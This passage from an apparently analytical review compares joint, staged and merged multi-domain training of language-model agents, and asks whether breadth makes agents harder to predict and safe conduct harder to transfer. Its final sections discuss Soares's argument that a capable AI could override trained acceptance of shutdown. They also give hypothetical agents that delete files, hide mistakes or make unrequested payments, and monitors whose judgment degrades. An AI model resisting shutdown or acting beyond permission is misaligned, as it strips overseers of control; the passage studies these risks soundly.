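The joint model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400. If the training mix was proportional to dataset size, the joint model had the equivalent of about 250 steps on mathematics, 220 on coding and fewer than 120 on tool use. It beat the mathematics and tool-use specialists with much less training in their domains, so training on other domains probably helped more than the raw gains suggest. Its losses in coding may only be due to having fewer coding steps than the specialist.

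Training on any one of the other four domains alone hardly changed the tool-use score from its starting value of 50.1. The researchers attributed this to the lack of tool calls in those domains' answers. Yet the same domains helped when the training data also included tool use, so a domain that gives no benefit on its own can evidently still support the learning of another.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics, on open-ended chat, and on both together, with two passes over each domain's data in every case. The joint model averaged 58.9 on mathematics, about 2.8 points below the mathematics-only model, and 38.0 on chat, about 9.9 points below the chat-only model. Even when the training mix was nine parts mathematics to one part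 chat, the joint model did worse on mathematics than the mathematics-only model.

The loss on chat came almost entirely from one of three benchmarks, AlpacaEval, where the joint model scored 26.2 and a chat-trained model from earlier work scored 57.2. On the other two, the scores differed by less than three points.

*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) used 8,000 prompts from each of three domains and found moderate losses in all three. The paper needs some caution because, on one of its two models, several baseline scores match Cai and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, although some appear under the names of different benchmarks. The table below uses results from the other model, which has four billion weights. It gives the transfer gain of joint reinforcement learning over single-domain reinforcement learning, in points, averaged where a domain has more than one benchmark.

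| Study and model size | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Logic | Instructions | Chat | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4 billion | +3.3 | −2.0 | +0.4 | – | +2.1 | – | +1.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 1.5 billion | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | +1.0 | – | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, 7 billion | −0.1 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −1.0 | – | – | – |
| Cai and colleagues, 7 billion | −2.8 | – | – | – | – | −9.9 | – |
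| Zhang and colleagues, 4 billion | −1.6 | – | – | – | −2.7 | −1.8 | – |

Most of the differences are small. Mathematics suffered only in the two studies that mixed it with chat. This may be because chat is scored differently from the other domains. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but the reward for a chat answer comes from another model's opinion of it. The studies also had different starting points. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the model had already imitated over four million chat examples before reinforcement learning began, and the paper acknowledges that this stage may have made transfer between domains easier. Cai and colleagues started from models without such a stage. None of the studies changed only one of these factors, so the role of chat is a guess.

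The training method mattered as well. Cai and colleagues applied gradient surgery separately to each part of the network and raised the joint model's chat average from 38.0 to 50.6, above the chat specialist, while mathematics rose slightly to 60.0. Gradient surgery has a poor record against well-tuned baselines, and Cai and colleagues tried only a few mixing ratios. Still, the result shows that the same network could learn mathematics without losing ten points on chat.

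### Training on one domain after another

Many developers train in stages instead, so the order matters. When Cai and colleagues trained the seven-billion-weight model on mathematics and then chat, it scored 9.6 points below the chat specialist on chat. In the reverse order, it scored 1.3 points below the mathematics specialist on mathematics. Forgetting can't explain either shortfall, because each was in the domain trained last. The model learned less from the second stage than a fresh model would have.

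The researchers call this rigidity and link it to the variety of the model's answers. Training on chat made the answers more varied, while training on mathematics made them more uniform, which left less variety for the reward to select from in the chat stage. The model also forgot some of what it had learned, more in chat than in mathematics.

The paper recommends starting with chat, but its own results for Llama, a model with eight billion weights, were better when training started with mathematics. The Llama model that learned chat first finished with a chat average of −0.1 (one of the benchmarks allows negative scores), compared with 31.0 for the one that learned mathematics first. Its average over all benchmarks was also lower, at 21.5 against 27.9. The better order differed between Llama and the other model, so a developer would have to test both orders.

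Zhang and colleagues trained a model on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, and tracked its scores through the three stages. After the first stage, it scored 52.7 on mathematics. The chat stage lowered this to 48.1, more than five points below its score before the first stage. Training on mathematics then raised it to 62.3, slightly above the specialist's 61.7. The model had no further training on the two earlier domains, and it finished 1.9 points below the specialist in instruction following and 3.0 points below the specialist in chat.

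Imitating correct answers in stages is much riskier. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics, science, coding and logic, one after another. With imitation, its average score over six benchmarks fell 8.3 points. With reinforcement learning, it rose 10.2 points, slightly more than the 9.3 points that separate specialists gained. Imitation worked well when the four domains were mixed, with a gain of 5.2 points compared with 5.5 for specialists, so the harm came from combining imitation with stages.

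Forgetting explains only part of that harm. Logic was the last domain in the sequence, yet the logic score fell from 31 to 11, while a model trained to imitate only logic answers reached 37. Something about the earlier stages had left the sequentially trained model unable to learn from the last one, which the theory of perpendicular updates doesn't explain.

Reinforcement learning in stages went well here but badly for Cai and colleagues. A likely reason is that all four of these domains, unlike chat, involve reasoning towards an answer that a program can check.

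### Training specialists first and merging them

If joint and staged training both cause problems, a developer can train the specialists separately and then combine them. The simplest method adds up the changes that each specialist's training made to the original weights. Zhu and colleagues report that merging reinforcement-learning specialists this way kept 94% of their performance in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 95% in one with seven billion.

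Those percentages overstate how well merging worked, because the original model already had most of that performance before the specialists were trained. The merged models kept 71% and 51% of the specialists' improvement over the original model. A short round of extra training, on 5% as much data as before, then brought them slightly above the specialists. Merging specialists trained by imitation produced a model that performed well below the original.

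The same paper contains a counterexample. The researchers trained another specialist on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes, and merged it with the mathematics specialist. The merged model was 4.0% worse than the mathematics specialist at mathematics and 6.0% worse than the games specialist at games. Merging the games and coding specialists lowered performance by 3.3% on coding and 4.9% on games. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce changes that can be merged without harm. However, the researchers trained these specialists separately, so the result doesn't show whether training one model on games and mathematics together would have caused the same harm.

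In *To Mix or To Merge*, the best merging method trained a new model on its own answers, with feedback from the specialist for each domain. The merged model averaged 61.6 over the nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the joint model. Joint training needed 58.3% as much computing time. When the researchers cut the specialists' training to 200 steps each, so that the two approaches used about the same computing time, the merged model's average fell to 57.0.

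But the joint model had lost an ability that none of the benchmarks measured. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning, without the final answer, and asked it whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 83.3 on this test. The five specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1, and two merged models scored 81.0 and 82.3. The joint model scored 58.1, and only 27.5 on instruction-following tasks.

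Some of this drop may come from the test's format, because the question had only one wording and any reply without a clear verdict counted as a "no". Even so, the contrast with the merged models is large, and anyone who looked only at the nine benchmarks would have concluded that joint training had done almost no harm.

### Which conditions matter most

The relatedness of two tasks matters, but their subjects are a poor guide to it. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on instruction following alone raised the AIME score from 56.0 to 67.8. Training on science raised it to 64.7 and training on coding to 61.6, though both subjects seem closer to mathematics. Whether two tasks reward the same habits probably matters more. The habit of checking an answer against a list of requirements is useful in mathematics, for example, and the habit of answering at a glance is harmful in most puzzles.

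Performance on a task usually improves as its share of the training data grows, but only up to a point. The model trained on 90% mathematics data still trailed the specialist. The tool-use results show that a model can also do well on a task with a small share of the data if the rest of the mix supports it.

Order and training method can matter more than the choice of tasks. Reversing the order of two training stages changed Llama's chat average by 31 points. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models by imitation on the same four domains, the smaller model scored 13.5 points higher with the domains mixed than with them in stages, and the larger model 16.4 points higher. Few differences between mixes of domains are nearly as large. This helps developers because they can choose how to train an agent, though often not what it must do.

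Model size is the condition that people disagree about most.

### Whether scale removes interference

The best evidence that negative transfer fades as models grow comes from models that share their weights among languages. In translation experiments by Shaham and colleagues, the harm to one language pair turned into a benefit in larger models. The formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted in *ATLAS* shows why this might happen. Going from one language to ten makes the part of the loss due to limited model size 29% larger, and the part due to limited data 9% smaller. As a model grows, the first part shrinks towards zero, while the second stays. Past some size, then, the benefit must outweigh the harm, as long as each language keeps as much text as before.

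There is reason to expect the same elsewhere, because a network with spare capacity can keep separate machinery for each task and still share whatever is useful to several. The reinforcement-learning studies above used models with at most eight billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. If joint training at that size lowers scores by only a point or two on most tasks, and sometimes raises them, the largest models probably lose very little. Gato's shortfall on Atari would then be a result of its small size, since the need to control a robot in real time limited it to about a billion weights in 2022.

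The first argument on the opposing side is that more weights can't reconcile contradictory demands. Suppose a chat reward favours long, friendly answers and a mathematics reward favours short ones. A large model can satisfy both if the prompt shows which kind of answer is wanted. When the prompt doesn't make that clear, the model falls back on a default, and a default that suits one task will be wrong for the other. Extra weights also don't protect a task that has been dropped from training, because the loss no longer penalises the model for getting worse at it.

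The results from Zhu and colleagues fit this view. Training by imitation in stages lowered the average score of their seven-billion-parameter model by 11.7 points and that of the smaller one by 8.3, a little over a fifth of the starting average in both cases. With joint reinforcement learning, the larger model gained 0.9 points less than its specialists and the smaller one 0.4 less. A nearly fivefold increase in size did not visibly reduce negative transfer.

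Developers also don't hold the number of tasks fixed. They build larger models partly to train them on more tasks, so the capacity available for each task may not grow. The formula from *ATLAS* can support this side too. Training on ten languages makes the part of the loss due to model size 29% larger at any scale. This penalty shrinks in absolute terms as models grow, but a specialist of the same size would always have a lower loss on that part.

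When models train jointly on a fixed set of tasks, with plenty of data for each and prompts that make the intended task clear, the evidence favours the view that scale removes negative transfer. The harm disappeared as models grew by a factor of more than 60, but those models learned only to translate. When models train in stages, the evidence suggests that the harm persists at larger sizes, although it comes from just two sizes of one model family. Reinforcement learning on a broad mix of tasks is closest to how developers now build agents, but there is little evidence either way for that setting. The missing experiment is to train models of five or six sizes on the same mix, with a full set of specialists at each size, and see whether the gap between generalist and specialists closes. It would be expensive, because each additional size needs an extra training run for every domain.

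## Whether interference makes a generalist agent harder to predict

Even if joint training barely lowers a large agent's average performance, its developer may not know which tasks the agent now does worse or which requests it will mishandle. The claim that interference between tasks makes generalist agents harder to predict rests on this possibility.

A developer might want to predict the average score of a model trained on a certain mix of tasks, or how adding or removing one task, such as travel bookings, would change performance on another, such as expense claims. The most detailed prediction is whether the finished agent will handle a particular expense claim correctly. Average scores are the easiest of the three to predict, so the claim that interference makes a generalist agent harder to predict is much weaker for them than for the other two.

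The argument has four premises:

1. How well an agent does a task depends on what else it trained on.
2. Nobody can work out that dependence by studying the tasks separately.
3. Developers change the training mix often.
4. Safety assurance, meaning justified confidence before release that an agent will behave acceptably, requires predictions about particular tasks or inputs.

Therefore, the more tasks an agent trains on, the weaker the assurance its developer can give.

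### What an average can hide

An average can hide much of the effect that other training has on a task. *To Mix or To Merge* compares its mathematics specialist with its joint model on each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. Each model tried every problem 64 times, and joint training raised the average from 70.4% to 73.4%. According to the paper's text, accuracy rose on 16 problems, fell on 11 and stayed the same on 3. However, its table shows 12 rises, 9 falls and 9 ties. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because one more success in 64 attempts raises a problem's accuracy by 1.6 points.

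By either count, most of the changes are small enough to be chance. Only seven are more than twice the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference with this many attempts:

| Problem | Mathematics specialist | Joint model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 70% | −21 points |
| 9 | 42% | 63% | +21 points |
| 10 | 5% | 55% | +50 points |
| 11 | 42% | 83% | +41 points |
| 12 | 42% | 91% | +49 points |
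| 20 | 81% | 58% | −23 points |
| 26 | 98% | 86% | −12 points |

The joint model's overall improvement comes entirely from problems 9 to 12. On the other 26 problems, it did about 2.4 points worse on average.

It is less clear that the other domains caused these changes. The joint model trained for more steps, and the paper has no second mathematics specialist to show how much two specialists would differ anyway. They might differ a lot. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 training runs, each starting from one of two small models, on mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved. The runs differed in their data and algorithms as well as their random seeds. What the runs had in common accounted for only 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for one starting model and 36% for the other. Chance in sampling the answers accounted for another 5% and 7%. The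 rest, more than half for both models, was specific to the run.

Training a specialist can also change its performance on other tasks. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics alone raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.1 to as much as 24.1 but made it worse at coding. The first premise is therefore true of any model that receives further training, however narrow.

### Predicting which tasks help each other

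The usual argument that nobody can predict transfer from separate tasks is that there are too many possible mixes of tasks for any developer to try. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, but because each task can be included or left out, they form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible mixes, even before anyone chooses the proportions or the order of training.

A large number of mixes can still follow a simple rule. If adding travel bookings changed the score on expense claims by the same amount whatever else was in the mix, and the same held for every other pair of tasks, then 380 such effects (one in each direction for every pair) and 20 single-task scores would be enough to calculate the scores for every mix. So the premise depends on whether the effects add up in this way and whether anyone can estimate them with little compute.

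Descriptions of the tasks don't help much to predict transfer. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) found that dataset similarity and training data quality often failed to explain transfer between two datasets. Less obvious properties, such as answer length, mattered more. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that transfer between reasoning domains was asymmetric and depended on their order. Gradients aren't a reliable guide either, since Lin and colleagues saw substantial damage even when two tasks' gradients were aligned. Mueller and colleagues conclude that current theories of how networks train and generalise cannot predict transfer.

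Researchers have done better by training a few models and extrapolating. In *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026) predict a task's transfer gain as a percentage of its single-task loss. They train one network on all the tasks and, at each step, use the dot product of the gradients to estimate how much the update for one task should lower another task's loss. They average these estimates over training to get a "task affinity" score for each pair. They then train networks on five or ten groups of tasks, measure the actual gains, and use these to correct the predictions for other groups.

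The tests covered four sets of seven to ten tasks. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual gains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The group results are based on ten trained groups. For tasks divided among two to four networks, the last column shows how much higher the total loss was with the division based on the predictions than with the best division found by direct search.

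| Tasks | Correlation for pairs | Correlation for groups | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of faces | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.3–2.1% |
| Temperature series | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.0–2.6% |
| Properties of molecules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.4–4.9% |
| Demand for public transport | 0.36 | 0.74 | 4.3–5.5% |

With a correlation of 0.45, the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in gains, yet the groupings based on them were nearly as good as the best ones. A developer can therefore group tasks reasonably well without being able to predict which tasks will perform worse.

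An earlier method appears far more accurate in its own paper's results, but it did poorly when Ayman and colleagues tested it. Measuring every pair among 100 tasks would require training nearly 5,000 models. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (Li, Sharma and Zhang, 2024) instead trains one model on all the tasks and uses its gradients to estimate how a model trained on any subset would perform, assuming that the network behaves almost linearly around the trained model. The estimates were within 2.7% of the true values and needed about 3% of the computation. When Ayman and colleagues compared the method's scores for pairs of tasks with actual gains, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.28.

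Both results can be right, because the 2.7% is an error in predicted performance, while a gain is a difference between two performances and can be smaller than that error. Suppose a task has a loss of 0.500 when trained alone and 0.490 when trained with others. An estimate 2.7% too high would put the joint loss at 0.503, which would wrongly suggest that joint training hurts the task.

Duan found the same contrast in language models. Information available before training, such as how often the starting model solved a problem, explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy (the variation that repeats across separate runs) for the two starting models. It explained only 30% and 24% for improvement. For one of the models, Duan also tried labels for each problem's topic, number of steps and other visible features, which explained only 2%.

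An existing trained model's gains on each problem predicted those of a new run from the same starting model better than all the advance information combined. The correlations were 0.52 and 0.33 for one starting model, and 0.34 and 0.17 for the other. Part of this advantage came from subtracting the same estimate of the starting model's accuracy from both runs' accuracies. With separate estimates, 0.52 fell to 0.37 and 0.34 to 0.28. The forecasts also don't transfer well between starting models, because the two models' gains on each problem had a correlation of only 0.25.

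Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, try to forecast side effects without any training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They show the model two worked examples from the planned training data and record which 100 features change most. In one test, 57% of these were also among the 100 that changed most during fine-tuning. They then score another domain by how strongly those features respond to it. After fine-tuning three models on 817 mathematics examples, they found correlations above 0.7 between this score and the changes in performance across subjects. The score is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and can't by itself distinguish harm from benefit.

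So the second premise holds for forecasts based on task descriptions, but it is too strong if it means that forecasting is hopeless. A few trial runs can show roughly which tasks will gain or lose. These forecasts still have large errors on particular tasks, and most of the evidence comes from small networks or from training on one subject.

### Forecasting averages

Averages are much easier to forecast. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted a formula for a model's loss on one kind of text:

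L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text and each h is one domain's share of that text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from trial runs. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, while the second term depends only on the mix. With 20 domains, the formula has 45 constants, far fewer than a million mixes.

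The formula's constants were estimated from models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights, using seven domains. The formula predicted the loss of models with three and seven billion weights on new mixes, with errors of about 0.3% to 2.5% for individual domains such as books and computer code. The test covered only four mixes for the three-billion-weight model and one for the seven-billion-weight model. A formula of this kind is less accurate when one domain has little data. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), predictions for a model size not used in the fit explained 65% of the variation in loss for German and 73% for mathematics.

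These formulas forecast the loss, but a buyer cares whether the model can do the work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found task performance more predictable, but only for models above a certain scale and with a fixed training mix. When models were trained only on general web text, their performance on general questions still improved with scale, but their performance on coding and mathematics fell back towards chance.

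Including the mix of training data in a forecast can make performance much easier to predict. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, studied 52 public models whose training data are known. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a formula based only on model size and amount of text explained 41% of the variation in scores among held-out models. Adding the share of training data from each of eight domains raised this to 92%.

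Their results also support the first premise. Removing code from one training mix lowered the exponent for data on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. Doubling the training text would therefore cut the part of the loss due to limited data by 27% with the full mix, but by only 12% without code. So performance on a task can depend heavily on the mix and still be predictable. The 92% probably overstates how well the method works, since 30 of the 52 models came from one project that deliberately varied its data, and the held-out models often resembled those used in the fit. The researchers also scored programming by the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, because many of the models were too small to write working programs.

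All of these forecasts concern pretraining. Nobody has shown that similar formulas work for reinforcement learning on a broad mix of agent tasks.

### The cost of changing the mix

Developers often change their data mixes, at least in pretraining. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo, an open language model, kept adding, dropping, splitting and correcting datasets while building three generations of it. The paper's experiments imitate this with five rounds of changes that end in 64 domains.

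They also show that a developer need not start over whenever the domains change. Their basic method trains three small models per domain plus three more, or 63 for 20 domains, and uses the results to predict the best mix for a large model. After a change, they kept the relative shares of the unaffected domains and recalculated only the rest. This took 74% fewer trial runs than recalculating everything and achieved 95% of the benefit. It works less well when the changed and unchanged domains affect the same tasks. Throughout, they aimed to improve the average over 52 tasks, not each task separately.

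Breadth clearly increases the testing that a finished model needs. Suppose a company has 20 office tasks and revises the training data for each once a year, at different times. With 20 specialists, each revision means retesting one model on one task, so the company runs 20 tests a year. With one generalist, any revision could affect all 20 tasks, so the company runs 400. This is a better reason than the count of possible mixes to think that breadth weakens assurance, because it assumes only that nobody can safely skip the other 19 tests. The company could get back to 20 tests by combining the revisions into one yearly release, but it would then have more trouble tracing a loss in performance to the revision that caused it.

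Such regression tests, which check whether an update has damaged something that used to work, catch many losses. *TUDUM* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights to reason in Turkish. The model's score on a routine test of instruction following fell from 88.6% to 72.9%, and later reinforcement learning on mathematics raised it only to 75.7% at best. The developers had not predicted the loss from the training data, but the test showed it before anyone had to rely on the model.

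A regression test can detect only the losses it measures. The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* became much worse at judging its own reasoning, but when it was given only its final answers to judge, its score rose slightly, from 71.8 before reinforcement learning to 73.9 after. A developer who had chosen that version of the test would have missed the decline.

### Predicting the result on a single input

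The kind of harm determines whether safety requires predictions about single inputs. If an agent makes small, unrelated mistakes in expense claims, its average error rate is enough to estimate the cost. But if a few requests could each cause serious harm, the developer needs to know which ones.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night. The other performs better overall but fails at random. The first is safer because a person can take over at night. The paper proposes testing each model together with an "assessor", a program that predicts from the input alone whether the model will succeed. The pair's score is how many inputs it can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

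A hypothetical example shows how much an assessor can matter. One agent fails on 100 of 1,000 requests, and its assessor sends 200 requests to a person, including 95 of the failures. The agent then makes 5 mistakes in the 800 requests it handles, an error rate of 0.6%. A better agent fails on 50 of the 1,000 requests, but its assessor does no better than chance at choosing which 200 to send to a person. That agent makes about 40 mistakes in the 800 requests it handles, an error rate of 5%.

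There are several ways to build an assessor. The one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses ratings of 18 kinds of demand that a question makes, such as the reasoning or knowledge it requires. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether coding agents will complete particular tasks. They adapt a method from human exams:

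probability of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two abilities add up to 1, the agent has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. The researchers estimate a new task's difficulty from its description, the existing code, a correct solution and the tests. On all four coding benchmarks, the method beat a baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task.

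The formula ranks the tasks in the same order of difficulty for every agent, so it can't represent an agent that joint training has made better at one kind of task and worse at another, which is what interference would do. It also can't make predictions about a model without test results for that model, so a developer who retrains the model has to test it again.

Other work suggests that predictions of errors don't carry over well between domains. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) looked for neurons whose activity shows that a model is making something up. In other domains, detectors built on code ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a true one an average of 50.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. In some pairs of domains, the neurons that signalled errors in one signalled correct answers in the other. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*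 (2025) found that a model's success varied widely even between tasks based on the same dataset, and that the model's ratings of its own skill were unreliable.

Monitoring a generalist therefore takes a lot of work, but a set of specialists would also need a detector for each domain. Specialists can also fail badly outside their training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning only on mathematics scored 75.6% on a standard mathematics test and 7.3% on the coding test HumanEval. However, a specialist's developer can state its domain and block everything else. This is harder with a generalist, which is meant to accept requests from many domains.

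None of these studies tests whether a generalist's errors are harder to predict than those of comparable specialists. A direct test would train both on the same data, build the same kind of assessor for each, and compare how many requests each could accept at the same error rate. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's: breadth makes assurance take more work, because there is more to retest after each change, but it may not make behaviour on any one input less predictable.

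### Unpredictable skill and unpredictable conduct

Most of this evidence concerns skill, meaning whether an agent can do a task. Conduct covers what an agent does with its skills, including whether it deletes files without permission or hides a mistake. A flight-booking agent with unpredictable skill may choose a bad connection, while one with unpredictable conduct may use a customer's card for something the customer never asked for.

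Unpredictable skill is mostly a nuisance when someone checks the work before it takes effect. It becomes dangerous when an error can't be undone, for example if an agent misreads an instruction and wipes a database. It is also dangerous when safety depends on the skill. An agent that screens emails for fraud, or checks another agent's reasoning, can let harm through by becoming worse at the job. The joint model got worse at judging its own reasoning, which would matter much more if a developer relied on the model as a monitor.

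An unexpected gain can be dangerous too. The joint model solved problem 10 of the AIME 55% of the time, while the specialist solved it 5% of the time. If the task had been breaking into a computer system, a developer who tested only the specialist would have badly underestimated what the joint model could do. Developers therefore need to test the finished generalist for dangerous skills, even if they have already tested a separate model trained on each part of the training mix.

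An agent's conduct may also depend on the rest of its training mix, since bad behaviour trained in one narrow area can spread to others. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an assessor could predict safety scores in the same way as it predicts success. But an assessor learns from examples of failure, and serious misconduct may be too rare to provide many. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses ten public agent benchmarks, the largest of which has 607 tasks. If an agent did something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, a single run of 607 similar tasks would miss it 94% of the time. The same agent would do it about 100 times in a million tasks.

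## Why safe conduct may transfer less well than skill

Developers cannot train or test an agent on every task it will meet, so they rely on lessons from some tasks carrying over to others. Skill often carries over. For example, reinforcement learning on Minesweeper made a model much better at FrozenLake. Safe conduct may carry over less well, so an agent may be capable of a new task but unable to do it safely.

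### Refusing a request and carrying one out safely

Most safety training and testing has concerned refusal in text, as Gupta, Saha and colleagues note in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026). If someone asks for help forging a prescription, the agent has to recognise the harm and decline. Nearly the same reply would work for a forged passport or bank statement.

Safe execution means doing a legitimate task while avoiding known dangers and handling any that arise. Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to add a customer to the company's records. A safe agent adds the customer but warns the salesperson if the phone number has only nine digits, the email address is obviously fake, or the record contains no way to reach the customer. Updating a sale requires different checks. The agent should notice if a deal marked as won is still listed with a 60% chance of closing, and it should tell the user before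 saving a change to a deal worth more than $5,000.

The safe action depends on the details of the task. Saving a record immediately is correct in one case and breaches policy in another, and users would soon ignore an agent that warned about everything. Some training methods add an option between acting and refusing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one that trains agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. It also notes that most such work uses agents that call named tools. The effect of calling a payment tool is fairly clear from the call itself, unlike the effect of a mouse click at some point on a screen.

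### Soares's argument about capabilities and alignment

In 2022, Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Alignment here means pursuing the goals the developers intended and accepting the limits they set.

Soares expects some AI system eventually to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. Soares argues that training on very different tasks tends to produce the same general skills for thinking accurately and usefully, and so compares good capabilities to an "attractor well". Goals have no such well on this view, because general skills serve almost any goal and so don't steer a system towards the one its developers want. If a system also has to keep running to achieve most goals, a capable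 system would have a reason to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led humans to leave more offspring, including hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires and invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their overriding goal.

Early commenters on the essay questioned the analogy. One pointed out that AI training differs from evolution and that any solution to alignment will exploit one of those differences, so the analogy alone can't show which proposals will fail. The same commenter asked why a system would learn to pursue goals coherently, including by avoiding shutdown, before it becomes superhuman at science. Another noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI designs learn a model of the world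 and a reward separately and then plan with both. This commenter thought the separation helps alignment generalise, though not nearly enough. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI.

Today's agents provide little evidence on this argument, which is about much more capable systems. Soares wrote in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would not be much evidence either way. By the same reasoning, current models' failures should count for little too. An agent that makes a forbidden payment because a user asked for it is not resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal of its own. But researchers can already test a related, more modest claim, that an agent's learned skills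 carry over to new tasks better than its learned safe conduct does.

### How sharply the right action changes between tasks

A theorem from May 2026 gives one reason to expect safe conduct to transfer less well than skill, and it does not depend on an AI having goals. In the theorem, a learner imitates a teacher on some tasks and then acts on others. An unsafe teacher only does the task, while a safe teacher also deals with the dangers. If the safe teacher's behaviour changes more sharply from task to task, the learner will find it harder to imitate on unseen tasks than the unsafe teacher's.

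The Lipschitz constant measures this sharpness. It is the most that the right action can change per unit change in the task:

Lip(K) = largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are descriptions of two tasks, K(Q) is the right way to act in task Q, and the double bars measure size. Suppose a new task differs by 0.1 from the nearest training task, and the learner acts just as it would in that training task. Its action is off by at most 0.2 if the Lipschitz constant is 2, but could be off by 2 if the constant is 20.

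The theorem applies to linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem. The state x, such as a drone's distance from its target in each direction, changes at every step:

next x = Ax + Bu + Dw

The agent chooses the control u, and w is a disturbance such as wind. Q sets the penalty for being off target, and R sets the penalty for using the controls. Only Q differs between tasks. Both teachers use a rule of the form u = −Kx, so learning a task means learning the matrix K. The unsafe teacher's K minimises the total penalty as if there were no disturbance. The safe teacher's K minimises the damage from the worst possible disturbance, which engineers call H∞ robustness.

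Under three technical conditions, the theorem states that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the system multiplies an error in one step without control. ‖B‖ is the strength of the controls, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some control can be used with little penalty. α lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the slowest-fading error is also the one that the controls correct most strongly and with the least penalty.

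With α = 1, ‖B‖ = 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, the bracket is 2 + 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 3, so the factor is 1/(3‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.05 the factor is about 6.7, so the safe rule's Lipschitz constant is at least 6.7 times the unsafe rule's. At ‖A‖ = 0.35 it is 0.95, which allows the safe rule to be slightly smoother than the unsafe one, so the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. With α = 0.9, this happens once ‖A‖ reaches about 0.24. The theorem also requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.36 in this example, so it covers only systems in which at least nearly two-thirds of any error disappears at each step without control.

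In one dimension, all the matrices are numbers and the problem has an exact solution. As q rises, the safe K rises at a rate of b/(r(1 − a)) until it reaches a/b, and then stays there. The unsafe K rises fastest near q = 0, at a rate of ab/(r(1 − a²)). The ratio of the two Lipschitz constants is therefore (1 + a)/a. The table uses b = 0.5 and r = 1, as above.

| a | Unsafe constant | Safe constant | Exact ratio | Theorem's minimum |
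|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 21 | 6.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 3.9 | 0.95 |

The safe rule is harder even where the theorem cannot show it. In the researchers' simulations with four and eight dimensions, the estimated ratio also stayed above one when the theorem's factor fell below one or its conditions failed.

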